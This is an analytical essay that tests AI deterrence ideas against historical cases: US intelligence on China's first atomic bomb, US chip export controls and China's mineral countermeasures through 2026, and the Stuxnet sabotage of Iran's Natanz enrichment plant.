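Delaney's estimate assumes that China would know when an American project had come close enough to superintelligence to be worth attacking. The United States faced a similar problem in the early 1960s, when China was building its first atomic bomb. American intelligence agencies watched the programme for years, while officials under John F. Kennedy and Lyndon Johnson studied ways of stopping it, including air strikes. Johnson eventually let China's first test go ahead. Burr and Richelson (2000), in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, reconstructed the episode from declassified records. Their account shows that a government can learn a lot from photographs of a rival's project and still get a lot wrong.

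### What American intelligence saw and missed

The Chinese government did not announce its nuclear sites and gave them uninformative names, such as Plant 404. The CIA learned little from agents or intercepted messages, so it relied on photography. Nationalist Chinese pilots flew the CIA's U-2 spy planes over the mainland from Taiwan, but the risk limited how often they flew. Satellites covered places the planes could not easily reach. The CORONA satellite programme had only two successful missions by December 1960 but completed 24 between January 1961 and June 1963.

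Even with more photographs, the analysts kept their main assumption, which was wrong, that China's first bomb would use plutonium. A bomb can use either plutonium, which comes from a reactor, or highly enriched uranium. The analysts expected plutonium because every earlier nuclear power had started with it and a first bomb needs much less plutonium than uranium. When a U-2 photographed a heavily guarded complex at Baotou in March 1963, they concluded that it contained a plutonium reactor, apparently because it resembled a French one, but the complex was a plant for nuclear fuel components.

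The uranium for the bomb came from an enrichment plant at Lanzhou. The Americans had photographed the plant, its power lines and a hydroelectric station that they thought would supply it. They calculated that the building had room for about 1,800 compressor stages, but weapons-grade uranium required 4,000. Taiwan's intelligence service believed that Lanzhou was already running in 1963, but nobody in Washington seems to have given the report any weight. The plant produced its first satisfactory highly enriched uranium in January 1964.

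The official forecasts moved about a good deal:

| Date of forecast | When analysts expected China's first test |
|---|---|
| December 1960 | Most probably 1963 |
| April 1962 | Early 1963 at the earliest, but probably after 1963 |
| July 1963 | Early 1964 at the earliest; late 1964 or 1965 with normal difficulties |
| 26 August 1964 | Probably after the end of 1964 |
| 15 October 1964 | Possibly at any time, and within six to eight months |

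China exploded its bomb on 16 October 1964, the day after the last of these. In the August forecast, *The Chances of an Imminent Communist Chinese Nuclear Explosion* (1964), CIA analysts recognised a tower and bunkers at Lop Nur, in western China, as a test site that could be ready in about two months. They admitted that it would be odd to prepare a site without having a bomb nearly ready, but they thought the Baotou reactor had started up in late 1963 at the earliest and could not supply a bomb before mid-1965. There was no reactor at Baotou, yet the analysts gave their deduction about it more weight than the test site they could see. The July 1963 forecast had come closer to the right date, but it also relied on the supposed Baotou reactor.

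Some individuals did better. Allen Whiting, a China specialist at the State Department, doubted that anyone would put up the tower without planning to use it soon. Two prominent nuclear scientists told the CIA that its experts were wrong to assume the bomb would use plutonium, but they could not prove it until American aircraft had collected debris from the explosion. On the day of the test, the White House's *Statement by the President on Chinese Communist Detonation of Nuclear Devices* (1964) said the test came as "no surprise". Four days later the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission told the cabinet that the bomb had contained uranium, which had surprised him.

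### Plans to stop the programme

In January 1963 McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security assistant, told the director of the CIA that the president considered a nuclear China "intolerable" and wanted to be ready to act. That April the Joint Chiefs of Staff gave the secretary of defense a list of measures that might force China to accept a ban on nuclear tests. The measures included sabotage by Nationalist Chinese forces, a naval blockade, conventional air attacks on the nuclear sites and the use of a tactical nuclear weapon. In his covering memo, General Curtis LeMay called overt force "unrealistic", since China might sign a treaty under pressure and then ignore it. He also warned of retaliation if the United States acted alone.

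Kennedy hoped for Soviet help, or at least consent. Unredacted's *The Possibility of an Accidental Drop on Chinese Nuclear Facilities* (2014) describes a White House meeting in June 1963 at which William Foster, head of the government's arms control agency, brought up an "accidental drop", presumably a bombing. Kennedy's envoy raised the Chinese programme in Moscow the following month, but the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would not discuss joint action. He expected a nuclear-armed China to become more restrained.

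Taiwan was keener, and in September 1963 Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of its leader, proposed commando raids on the nuclear sites. Kennedy asked whether planes could carry 300 to 500 men to Baotou without the Chinese shooting them down, and the two governments set up a group to study the idea. In December, after Kennedy's assassination, the Joint Chiefs completed a plan for a conventional air attack. It needed so many flights that they also proposed studying a nuclear attack.

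By then civilian officials had talked about an attack for almost a year, but none had analysed it in detail until Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, wrote *An Exploration of the Possible Bases for Action* (1964). He expected an attack to put the plants out of operation for four or five years at best, after which the United States would have to decide whether to attack again in worse conditions. A more lasting result would require destroying research laboratories and probably killing their staff, but photographs could not identify the laboratories because they looked much like other buildings.

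He also doubted that analysts had found every production site. The two known sites he named were Baotou, with its supposed reactor, and Lanzhou, which he believed was unfinished. He did not name Jiuquan, where Chinese workers made the first nuclear components for the bomb that same month. An attack on the two sites he named would still have done serious damage, because the enrichment plant was at Lanzhou. A raid on Baotou alone, the target Kennedy had discussed with Chiang, would have left that plant running.

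Robert Johnson thought covert action was the easiest kind of action politically. A hundred men dropped from aircraft might overwhelm the guards at one site and wreck key equipment, though few people would believe that Taiwan had acted without American approval. The Chinese might also keep the attack secret and make superficial repairs, so that later photographs would not show whether the reactor still worked.

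### Why Lyndon Johnson let the test happen

On 15 September 1964 President Johnson's senior advisers met over lunch at the State Department. They decided that letting China test was better than taking "unprovoked unilateral U.S. military action". They kept open the possibility of attacking the sites if war broke out, and of acting jointly with the Soviet Union. Johnson approved this the same day. *Memorandum of Discussion at Luncheon* (McCone, 1964), the CIA director's own record, describes an exchange about whether to send another U-2. Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, said that knowing exactly when China would test was of little use to him, because he could think of no political action he would take as a result.

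President Johnson had several reasons for restraint. He was campaigning for election on a peace platform, and he did not want the conflict in Vietnam to grow into a war with China. The Soviet ambassador rebuffed Bundy again ten days after the lunch. Restraint also looked safe because Robert Johnson had argued that a small Chinese arsenal would not change the balance of power in Asia, given overwhelming American nuclear superiority and the caution China's leaders showed in practice.

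Not everyone agreed. One Pentagon office warned in October 1964 that by 1980 any serious conflict with China might threaten 100 million American lives (Burr 2014, *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964 Part II*). An official at the arms control agency objected that Robert Johnson had given too little weight to the effect on other countries, which might be less inclined to build bombs if China lost its own.

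After deciding not to attack, the administration used its intelligence to try to make the Chinese test seem less impressive. On 29 September the State Department announced that a test might be near. According to a State Department record, Rusk later told members of Congress that several ambassadors had found the warning very useful. The test nevertheless badly shook Taiwan's government, which demanded strikes on the nuclear sites. Intelligence reports suggested that the leaders of India and Japan were considering bombs of their own. The United States kept watching the programme and tried to slow it through trade controls, but did not attack.

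The bomb did not bring the aggression that Kennedy had feared, and Burr and Richelson judge that an attack would have done far more harm than good. Accurate monitoring doesn't explain this outcome, since the analysts had misjudged the material, the plants and the date. Johnson could tolerate those mistakes because his advisers expected to be able to deter China after it had the bomb. MAIM assumes the opposite, that a rival with superintelligence might be impossible to deter. A government that believes this cannot wait until its rival has succeeded to find out what its analysts got wrong.

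### What an outsider can see of an AI project

A large AI project has some of the same visible parts as the enrichment plant at Lanzhou. Satellites can photograph the buildings, substations and cooling equipment, and analysts can use the photographs to estimate how much power a data centre can draw. They can then make a rough estimate of the number of chips. If a site can draw 300 megawatts and each chip needs 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, the site can power about 200,000 chips. An error of 20 per cent either way in the power estimate would give a range of 160,000 to 240,000, which is still good enough to tell a leading project from a minor one. Analysts can also check the result against trade records and company accounts.

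None of this shows what the chips are doing. A building full of chips looks much the same from above whether it is training a new model, answering customers' questions or running AI systems that do AI research. Photographs also don't reveal a project's algorithms or how much of the research AI is doing. A company may publish its own figures on automated research, but it chooses what to count, and a rival government cannot check them independently. Robert Johnson had the same difficulty with laboratories, but it is more serious here because the red line that Hendrycks proposes depends on this kind of activity.

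Jason Ross Arnold's case against relying on MAIM, published in AI Frontiers, centres on this gap. He argues that the framework focuses too heavily on compute, chips and data centres, when a breakthrough might come from new algorithms, model designs or more efficient use of data. His main evidence is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025. Its developers spent considerably less than American companies spent on their leading models and needed much less infrastructure. Senior officials from the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them.

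DeepSeek-R1 is good evidence that counting chips is a poor way to measure how advanced a laboratory is. It is weaker evidence that a project could reach superintelligence without a large data centre, because better algorithms also help whoever has the most chips. Arnold's problem is also harder than this example suggests. Foreign governments learned what DeepSeek had achieved because the company released the model, which a secret military project would not do.

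Arnold also expects the work to be spread across many places. He counts at least a dozen American laboratories developing frontier models, several with more than one site, and thinks Chinese laboratories are harder to infiltrate. The number of sites matters a great deal if automated research can run on a modest share of the chips in an ordinary commercial data centre. Hendrycks and Khoja assume that the most dangerous work needs the largest data centres, in which case the number matters less because a foreign agency can start with those.

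He also worries that a laboratory might make a breakthrough and use it before a rival's analysts understood it. American analysts had about ten weeks to study the August 1964 photographs of Lop Nur before China tested its bomb, and they still had not agreed on what the photographs meant.

### How often an alarm would be right

When forbidden projects are rare, false alarms are more common than intuition suggests. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that a rival is running a forbidden project. Monitoring detects such a project 80 per cent of the time, and wrongly raises an alarm over an innocent one 10 per cent of the time. In 1,000 such cases, 50 would involve a forbidden project, and 40 of those would cause an alarm. Of the 950 innocent cases, 95 would also cause one. Only 40 of the 135 alarms, or about 30 per cent, would be correct.

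With these made-up numbers, perfect detection would raise the 30 per cent only to 34, while cutting false alarms from 10 per cent to 1 would raise it to 81. An intelligence agency therefore gains most by learning what harmless projects look like. A rival with nothing to hide also gains from showing that, which is one attraction of agreed inspection.

An agency can also wait for a second or third alarm. If each alarm comes from an independent source with the same error rates, the results are as follows:

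| Alarms required before acting | Chance that the project is forbidden | Share of forbidden projects caught |
|---|---|---|
| One | 30% | 80% |
| Two | 77% | 64% |
| Three | 96% | 51% |

If the agency requires near-certainty, it misses almost half of the projects it is looking for. Even this estimate is optimistic, because the sources may not be independent. In 1963 the security fences at Baotou, the shape of its buildings and the expectation of a plutonium bomb seemed to support one another, but analysts had interpreted the fences and buildings in light of that expectation.

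In the example, a single alarm justifies more monitoring, which does less harm than most other responses if the alarm is false. A government that withholds chips after one alarm will target an innocent project about seven times in ten, but it can resume sales if it discovers the mistake. Covert sabotage is harder to undo. An innocent developer that finds out about the sabotage will have a new reason to hide its work, which makes later alarms less reliable. An air strike after a false alarm could start a war over a commercial data centre.

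The example also shows when a government would attack despite the risk of a false alarm. With 95 false alarms for every 40 correct ones, attacking after a single alarm makes sense only if stopping a forbidden project is worth more than about 2.4 times the harm of hitting an innocent one. If attacks succeed only half the time, the figure rises to almost 5. The stakes in an ordinary dispute would rarely be that high, but a government that thinks a rival's superintelligence would end its independence may easily decide that they are. Pointing out the false-alarm rate would therefore do least to restrain the most frightened government.

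### When watching looks like preparing to attack

In the autumn of 1963 the United States tried to fly a U-2 with an infrared camera over Baotou to find out whether the supposed reactor there was running. The attempt failed. The Americans wanted to know partly because a running reactor would have been off limits to attack. The flight was therefore meant to help choose targets as well as to monitor the program, and Chinese officials who learned of it would have been right to assume so.

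Photographing a site cannot damage it, but an intruder in a computer network who can read the files from a training run may also be able to alter or delete them. Governments that want the option of a cyberattack also have to break in long before they decide whether to attack. The American cybersecurity scholar Ben Buchanan called the result the cybersecurity dilemma. A state breaks into a rival's networks partly to protect itself from surprise. The rival discovers the intrusion, cannot tell its purpose, and prudently prepares for an attack, which alarms the first state.

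Monitoring can also be hard to distinguish from theft. Arnold warns in AI Frontiers that access good enough to reveal a rival's progress may also reveal how to copy it. The most important facts, such as the algorithms and the amount of automated research, are mainly visible from inside the rival's network. MAIM therefore depends most on monitoring from inside the network, which the rival is most likely to mistake for sabotage.

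The line above monitoring, between learning about a project and interfering with it, does well on some of Kahn's five questions and poorly on others. It is easy to define, since "look but don't touch" means much the same in any language, and all of the violence lies above it. It has some basis in convention, because the United States and the Soviet Union tolerated much of each other's spying, although Arnold notes that botched missions sometimes came close to causing a dangerous escalation. Crossing it would provoke very little emotion, because hardly anyone would be horrified by a corrupted file.

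The distinction between monitoring and attack is clearer for some methods than for others. Both sides can recognize satellite photography as monitoring, but they cannot easily tell a spy inside a network from a saboteur who has not yet acted. States could make the distinction clearer by monitoring from outside wherever possible, but they would then learn less about the algorithms and automated research that worry them most.

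## Denial: chip export controls and China's replies since 2022

A government that cannot see how a rival uses its chips can still try to limit how many the rival gets. The United States has done this to China since October 2022, and China has replied by restricting exports of minerals that American industry needs. American officials have mostly justified the controls on military grounds rather than fear of superintelligence. These four years are still the best evidence of how denial works in practice, and the 2025 MAIM ladder does not include denial as a measure.

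### Moves and countermoves

The October 2022 rules required licences for chips that both calculated quickly and exchanged data quickly with other chips. Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the leading AI chips, responded with versions for China that stayed within the limits. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* describes these versions. The A800 and H800 calculated about as fast as the A100 and H100 but exchanged data more slowly. The Commerce Department restricted both in October 2023, and Nvidia replaced them with the H20, which had only about 15 per cent of the arithmetic power of its contemporary, the H200. But the H20's ample memory bandwidth made it good at inference, the running of finished models.

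The table gives ChinaTalk's estimates of legal sales. An H100-equivalent counts any chip by its speed at arithmetic relative to Nvidia's H100.

| Nvidia chip | On sale to China | Chips sold | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 2020 to October 2022 | 198,000 | 62,000 |
| A800 | October 2022 to October 2023 | 121,000 | 38,000 |
| H800 | October 2022 to October 2023 | 116,000 | 116,000 |
| H20 | After October 2023, until April 2025 | 1,495,000 | 224,000 |

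China got more computing power from one year of H800 sales under the new rules than from two years of A100 sales before them.

In December 2024, after the Biden administration extended its chip controls again, China banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials, which manufacturers use in semiconductors and weapons. VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) notes that many people saw the ban as retaliation. In April 2025 China began to require export licences for seven rare earths, metals used in powerful magnets, more in response to President Trump's tariffs than to chip controls. The same month, Washington stopped sales of the H20 chip to China. It allowed them again in July, and China then restricted imports of the chip.

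Each government then extended its controls further into other countries. In September 2025 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes American export rules, issued the Affiliates Rule. The rule extended the licensing requirements for blacklisted companies to any firm at least half owned by them, according to International Trade Insights (2025). In October China announced controls that for the first time covered products made abroad with Chinese rare earths, a method the United States had long used for semiconductors, according to the newsletter Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). Washington planned an extra 100 per cent tariff. Trump and Xi Jinping met in South Korea at the end of that month, and both governments suspended their newest measures for a year. China also suspended its 2024 minerals ban.

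Trump went further in December 2025 by saying that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The January 2026 rule, published in the Federal Register, limited shipments of a chip to China and Macau to half the number American customers received. It also required buyers to screen their remote users. Over the six months to May, the administration approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies, according to a congressional committee figure reported in The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback*. Far fewer reached their buyers, because Beijing wanted companies to use domestic chips. About 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong pending permission to enter the mainland, according to a Reuters report cited in Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*.

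In early November 2026 both governments extended the truce, but only to 10 January 2027. A week later BIS issued a rule on remote access, the renting of chips over the internet. The rule, described in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), requires exporters to get a licence if they know that their chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that supplies more than a set amount of computing to Chinese companies. That amount equals about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*. The rule also requires licences for exports to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, which the Commerce Department suspects are smuggling routes.

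China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. The same day, Nvidia announced without explanation that it had stopped shipping H200s and related chips to China, after sales of $2.4 billion in the previous quarter. On 24 November, China extended the suspension of its minerals ban by two months. Licensed H200 sales to China were still legal in early December, but Nvidia had not resumed them.

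### How much computing power China has anyway

ChinaTalk estimates that China has about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, or 14 per cent of a world total of 20 million. The figure is the sum of four estimates, some very rough.

| Source of computing power | H100-equivalents | 90 per cent range | Share of China's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 | 36% |
| Chinese chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 | 32% |
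| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | 16% |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1,345,000 | 16% |

On these figures, renting and smuggling together roughly doubled the computing power China would have had from its own chips and legal imports. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, divided the total differently but reached a similar result, attributing 24 per cent of China's computing power to renting and 22 per cent to smuggling, as reported in Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. shuts China's back door to Nvidia chips*.

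Estimates of smuggled chips' share of China's computing power differ partly because they use different totals. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts smuggling through 2025 at 660,000 H100-equivalents, about a third of China's computing power excluding rented chips. If rented chips make up 24 per cent of the total when included, the smuggled share falls to about 25 per cent, close to the estimate of 22 per cent.

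The rest of the disagreement reflects real uncertainty about how much is smuggled. Epoch's 90 per cent range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents, largely because nobody knows whether investigators detect a tenth of the smuggling or most of it. Epoch's central estimate could be too low because of a single case, that of the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed. Epoch's list of allegations includes about $1.7 billion worth of chips missing from Megaspeed, but the Wall Street Journal put the company's shipments to China at about $12 billion, according to La República's *Nvidia endurece los controles sobre sus chips en el extranjero* (2026). At the price per unit of computing power in Epoch's list, $12 billion would buy about 780,000 H100-equivalents, more than Epoch's central estimate for all smugglers combined. Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing.

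Estimates of how much computing power China rents also differ. ChinaTalk's figure implies that rented chips add 57 per cent to the computing power inside China, while the Institute for Progress figure implies 32 per cent. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King 2026) suggests that even a modest share of American cloud computing could add more than 60 per cent.

The controls have been most effective where China has to manufacture for itself. David Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, cites estimates that Huawei, China's leading AI chip company, will produce chips in 2026 with the combined computing power of 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300s. The equivalent American figure is 6.89 million. CEIAS's *Where China’s AI chip supply chain stands in 2026* (2026) finds the worst bottlenecks in memory and in lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon.

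The effect on Chinese models is harder to see. Wildeford and Delaney thought they were only about six months behind in 2025, although Chinese laboratories had far less computing power than American ones. Better methods can make up for some missing chips, as DeepSeek showed, and so can copying. The remote-access rule may have more effect. Korea JoongAng Daily relays reports that Moonshot AI gave up a $150 million lease on data-centre capacity in Indonesia, and that the rule could delay Zhipu AI's next model into 2027. But Zhipu had planned to release the model in November, and the rule took effect on the 19th of that month, so it is unlikely to be the whole explanation for any delay.

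### Stepping back down

A government can reverse a denial measure. The United States stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025 and allowed them again in July, without having to rebuild anything or compensate anyone.

Both governments have preferred to suspend their controls rather than repeal them. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) points out that BIS can reinstate the Affiliates Rule without further notice. Suspending a rule lets a government de-escalate while keeping the threat, but it gives the other side little reason to relax, especially when the suspension lasts only two months.

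The other side may also refuse the concession. Beijing was openly keeping out the 600,000 chips waiting in Hong Kong. An H200 does arithmetic about as fast as an H100, so those chips had nearly as much computing power as Epoch thinks smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025. Refusing them makes sense if Chinese officials expect Washington to change its mind again, since an industry that depends on the H200 would then be in trouble.

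Relaxing an export control is harder to undo than imposing one, because the US government can lift a ban at any time but cannot recover chips that a Chinese laboratory has already installed. If selling them was a mistake, they still add to the rival's computing power for years. Under a mistaken ban, the United States loses some sales and goodwill until it lifts the ban.

Frequent reversals also make the purpose of the controls less clear. Nvidia had agreed to give the US government 15 per cent of its revenue from AI chip sales in China, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*. If Washington will relax its controls for money or minerals, Beijing can reasonably see them as a trade weapon. The remote-access rule also did not follow any announced Chinese red line, so a Chinese laboratory that wanted it lifted would not know what to stop doing. Rush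 Doshi, a former White House official quoted by VOA, attributed the rule to a scandal over the links between Nvidia's chief executive and a businesswoman whom American authorities suspected of spying for China, an accusation Beijing denied.

### Acting before the danger is certain

Sabotage reduces the computing power a rival already has, whereas a sales ban only slows the growth of that power. If a country owns a million chips and would buy another million every year, a ban that stops 60 per cent of the purchases still lets it add 400,000 chips a year.

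| Years after the ban | Chips without the ban | Chips with the ban | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 million | 1.0 million | 0% |
| 1 | 2.0 million | 1.4 million | 30% |
| 2 | 3.0 million | 1.8 million | 40% |
| 4 | 5.0 million | 2.6 million | 48% |

Real bans work even more slowly, because companies stockpile chips beforehand and find gaps in the rules afterwards. For their first year, the 2022 rules did not cover the H800, a chip Nvidia designed for China to stay within the limits. Controls on chipmaking tools take even longer to work, because they limit chips from factories that the rival has yet to build or expand.

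Export controls come too late if a government waits until its spies report an intelligence recursion. The first American rules came out almost two months before ChatGPT. Nobody could then have identified a particular Chinese project as dangerous, so the rules had to cover a whole class of chips and everyone in China who wanted them. Denial that comes early enough to work will mostly affect innocent companies, and the target will have good grounds for calling it an attack on its economy. In Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026), Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun accused Washington of "unjustifiably suppressing the development of China's high-tech industries".

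Rented chips are an exception, because their owner can cut off the customer at once. The remote-access rule gives data centres that already supply large amounts of computing to Chinese companies 90 days to obtain a licence. This gives the United States a reason to rent chips rather than sell them, since a country that rents its computing power from American suppliers could lose it in the same week that a dangerous project came to light. But the threat works only while China is renting. By carrying it out in 2026, when no such project had come to light, Washington gave Chinese companies a reason never to depend on rented American computing again. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) had warned in May that the success of such controls would depend on their scope, technical enforcement and difficult questions of definition.

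### When each side controls a different input

In RAND's terms, American chip controls are mainly instrumental because they help to disable the AI projects that worry Washington. A laboratory cannot train large models without advanced chips. China's mineral controls are mainly suggestive, since they give Beijing something to bargain with but would do little to stop an American training run, at least in the short term. A shortage of rare earths mostly hurts makers of cars, wind turbines and missiles.

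Suggestive measures can still win a bargain, as China's did in 2025, when Washington suspended the Affiliates Rule in return for rare earths. NDTV Profit's *US Chip Curbs Force Xi To Weigh Response Before Trump Summit* describes a tacit understanding that followed, in which the United States held off on new technology restrictions while minerals flowed. A year later, when the remote-access rule broke that understanding, China protested but left its minerals ban suspended and welcomed Trump warmly to a summit in Shenzhen. An economist quoted in NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* thought Xi's best option was to keep Trump friendly, because officials around Trump wanted to go further.

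Neither side has had escalation dominance at this rung. Both have also been careful about what they traded away. The United States kept its ban on Nvidia's best chips throughout, and China kept the export licence requirements it imposed in April 2025 on seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium, which are used in high-performance magnets.

The balance may change with how long each side needs to find a substitute for what the other withholds. Trump claimed in November 2026 that the United States would have all the rare earths it needed in ten months. That is optimistic, since China refines more than 90 per cent of the world's supply according to Global Rift, or about 70 per cent according to Exame's *China dá mais dois meses de trégua aos EUA* (2026). But refining is a known industrial process, whereas Chinese companies have spent years trying to match the most advanced lithography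 machines. China's rare earth controls would probably do harm sooner than US chip controls, but they would also be easier to escape. If so, Beijing has a reason to use them before the United States finds a substitute, and the truce is less secure than its repeated extensions suggest.

### The oil embargo of 1941

Lists of measures against AI projects rank denial below force because it destroys nothing, but the target may not see it as milder. In July 1941, after Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina, the United States froze Japan's assets. The freeze soon cut off American oil, which made up most of Japan's supply, and Japan had reserves for perhaps two years. Its leaders could accept American terms, let the navy's fuel run down, or seize the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies. They decided to seize the oilfields, and attacked Pearl Harbor that December to keep the American fleet from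 interfering. Some historians think that Franklin Roosevelt never intended a complete embargo, and that the officials who ran the freeze created one by refusing to release money for oil.

The comparison with the 1941 oil embargo on Japan fails in several ways. A navy uses up its oil, but a laboratory that cannot buy more chips can keep using the ones it has. Japan could hope to pump oil from captured wells, but China could not count on making chips in captured Taiwanese factories, because they depend on foreign machines, materials and engineers. Japan also had no bargaining tool comparable to China's rare earths, and neither Japan nor the United States had nuclear weapons at the time.

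Japan's response to the oil embargo is relevant to chip controls because its government expected to be weaker every year it waited. Chinese leaders don't appear to reason that way about AI at present. Kyle Chan told a congressional committee that policymakers in Beijing care more about efficient models, wide adoption and robots than about AGI, partly because chips and capital are scarce. If they became convinced that superintelligence would be decisive, they could see the chip controls much as Tokyo saw the embargo.

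### Withholding and damaging

Judged by Kahn's five questions, the line between withholding goods and damaging property is one of the better ones on an AI escalation ladder. Anyone can understand the difference between refusing to sell a machine and breaking it, and every violent step is above the line. States have long answered embargoes with embargoes, and since 2022 China and the United States have answered denial with more denial, tariffs and protests.

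Differences in anger support the line less than one might expect. Dexter Roberts of the Atlantic Council told NDTV Profit that export controls upset Beijing more than practically anything except perhaps Taiwan. Destroying a data centre would surely cause more anger, but measures below the line have already caused much of it.

Technology is also blurring the line between denial and sabotage. La República reports that Nvidia will require some foreign cloud companies to use software that verifies the identity and location of its chips. This monitoring supports denial without damaging anything. If the seller could also switch off a chip after delivery, the customer would be left with a machine that no longer worked, and might well call that sabotage. Cutting off rented chips in the middle of a training run would raise the same difficulty, because the developer would lose the run whether it owned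 the chips or rented them.

There is no obvious place to stop below the line. The American rules depend on processing speeds, ownership shares, lists of countries and a limit of about 330 chips, and in each case a slightly different choice would have worked as well. Companies that fear punishment tend to settle on zero, the one amount nobody can dispute. Nvidia's distributors have reportedly told customers that they will not sell to anyone who rents any computing power to Chinese businesses. If that practice spreads, China will face something closer to a complete embargo than the rules require, as Japan may have in 1941.

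## Covert sabotage: Stuxnet

Careful sabotage leaves the victim unsure whether anyone is to blame, whereas a customer knows at once when a supplier stops selling it chips. The best-documented attempt to slow a rival's strategic project this way is Stuxnet, malicious software that damaged centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's main uranium enrichment plant, in the late 2000s. (A centrifuge spins uranium gas at high speed to concentrate the isotope used in reactors and bombs.) Journalists and researchers attribute Stuxnet to the United States and Israel, though neither government has acknowledged it. Outsiders know its aims mainly from officials who spoke anonymously to reporters, and its effects mainly from inspectors' counts of centrifuges.

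### Between air strikes and doing nothing

By the mid-2000s, sanctions and diplomacy had failed to stop Iran from enriching uranium. *Clandestine Distortion and Sanctions* (Vićić, Davis and Mehta, 2025) recounts that Vice President Dick Cheney wanted air strikes on Natanz, and that Defence Secretary Robert Gates talked President George W. Bush out of attacking a third Muslim country. Israel was also pressing for a strike. *The technopolitics of cybersecurity* (Aanonsen, 2025) describes Bush as facing two bad choices: backing an Israeli attack, or continuing negotiations that might not reassure Israel and might give Iran more time. He told his staff he needed a third option, and US Strategic Command proposed a cyber operation.

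Barack Obama sped up the operation. He reportedly told aides that if it failed, sanctions and diplomacy would have no time to work, because Israel might attack and start a wider war. The sabotage was therefore meant both to slow Iran and to give Israel a reason to wait.

The planners wanted the damage to build up slowly. One participant explained that sudden, wholesale destruction would have revealed the attack, whereas a long run of breakdowns would look like incompetence. Centrifuges of this type normally broke at a rate of up to 10 per cent a year, but at Natanz the rate may have passed 20 per cent. Iranian managers blamed one another, shut down large blocks of machines and fired scientists. The designers had programmed the software to delete itself in 2012, but a coding error let it spread outside Iran, and computer security experts in Belarus discovered it in 2010.

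Secrecy also limited what the attackers could do. In *A Cyber Disagreement* (2014), Jon Lindsay and Lucas Kello debated whether computer attacks have transformed international politics. Lindsay, who doubted it, pointed out that Stuxnet only made enrichment less efficient, although it might have caused a catastrophic breakdown. He took this restraint, after years of preparation, as a sign that the planners feared getting caught.

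### How long a delay?

*Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010) uses quarterly reports from the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors visited the plant. Installed centrifuges peaked at 8,692 in November 2009. In late 2009 or early 2010, Iran removed and replaced about 1,000 of them, or between 11 and 12 per cent. At the usual failure rate, a plant of that size would lose about 870 centrifuges a year, or about 220 every three months. If the 1,000 broke within about three months, the failure rate was more than four times the usual rate.

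The link between Stuxnet and the centrifuge breakdowns is an inference. Most of the problems occurred in one part of the plant, where the number of centrifuge groups enriching uranium had already fallen from 12 in June 2009 to six in November. Badly made parts could also have caused the breakdowns, and Albright and colleagues could not confirm that Natanz used the equipment the software was written to attack. Meanwhile, the plant's output of low-enriched uranium rose, possibly because the operators prioritized the machines that still worked.

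Estimates of the delay range from two years to none. American officials claimed 18 months to two years, according to *Stuxnet* in *Inquiries Journal*, while Vićić and colleagues put the disruption at less than a year. Albright's institute concluded in a draft report, quoted in Daily Alert's *Iran's Natanz Nuclear Facility Recovered Quickly from Stuxnet Cyberattack* (2011), that Stuxnet helped slow the plant's expansion in 2010 but did not delay the accumulation of uranium. Lindsay, quoted by the Cato Institute, saw at best a temporary drop in the rate of enrichment. In *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, Barzashka (2013) called the evidence of damage circumstantial and suggested that the attack may have helped Iran. Her reasons, according to Physics Today's *Stuxnet may have helped more than harmed Iran's nuclear program* (2013), were that the attack exposed weaknesses Iran might not otherwise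 have found, and that after its discovery Iran installed more centrifuges and enriched uranium to higher levels.

Some of these estimates don't really conflict, because a plant can expand more slowly while producing more uranium. Iran's stockpile of low-enriched uranium grew from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 in 2013, which rules out a lasting halt but doesn't show how much Iran would have had without the attack. Barzashka's suggestion that Stuxnet was a net benefit to Iran has the same weakness, since the programme was already growing before the attack. The evidence best supports the view that Iran lost some months of expansion and little or no uranium. Lindsay later saw Stuxnet as part of two decades of secret campaigns, according to the Hertie School in Berlin, which hosted him, and no single figure for delay would capture the effect of those campaigns.

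A delay of a few months may matter much more in AI than in a nuclear program, so a state that feared an intelligence recursion might consider sabotage worth the risk.

### Why it did not become a war

In November 2010, President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad said that hostile software had caused problems in "a limited number of our centrifuges". Ali Akbar Salehi, the head of Iran's atomic agency, said that his staff had caught the virus before it could do harm. Albright and colleagues commented that, if Stuxnet did hit Natanz, the inspectors' data implied far more serious damage than either man had acknowledged. Iran's leaders had little reason to publicize the damage, since they would have had to explain how the attackers got in and why Iran was not retaliating.

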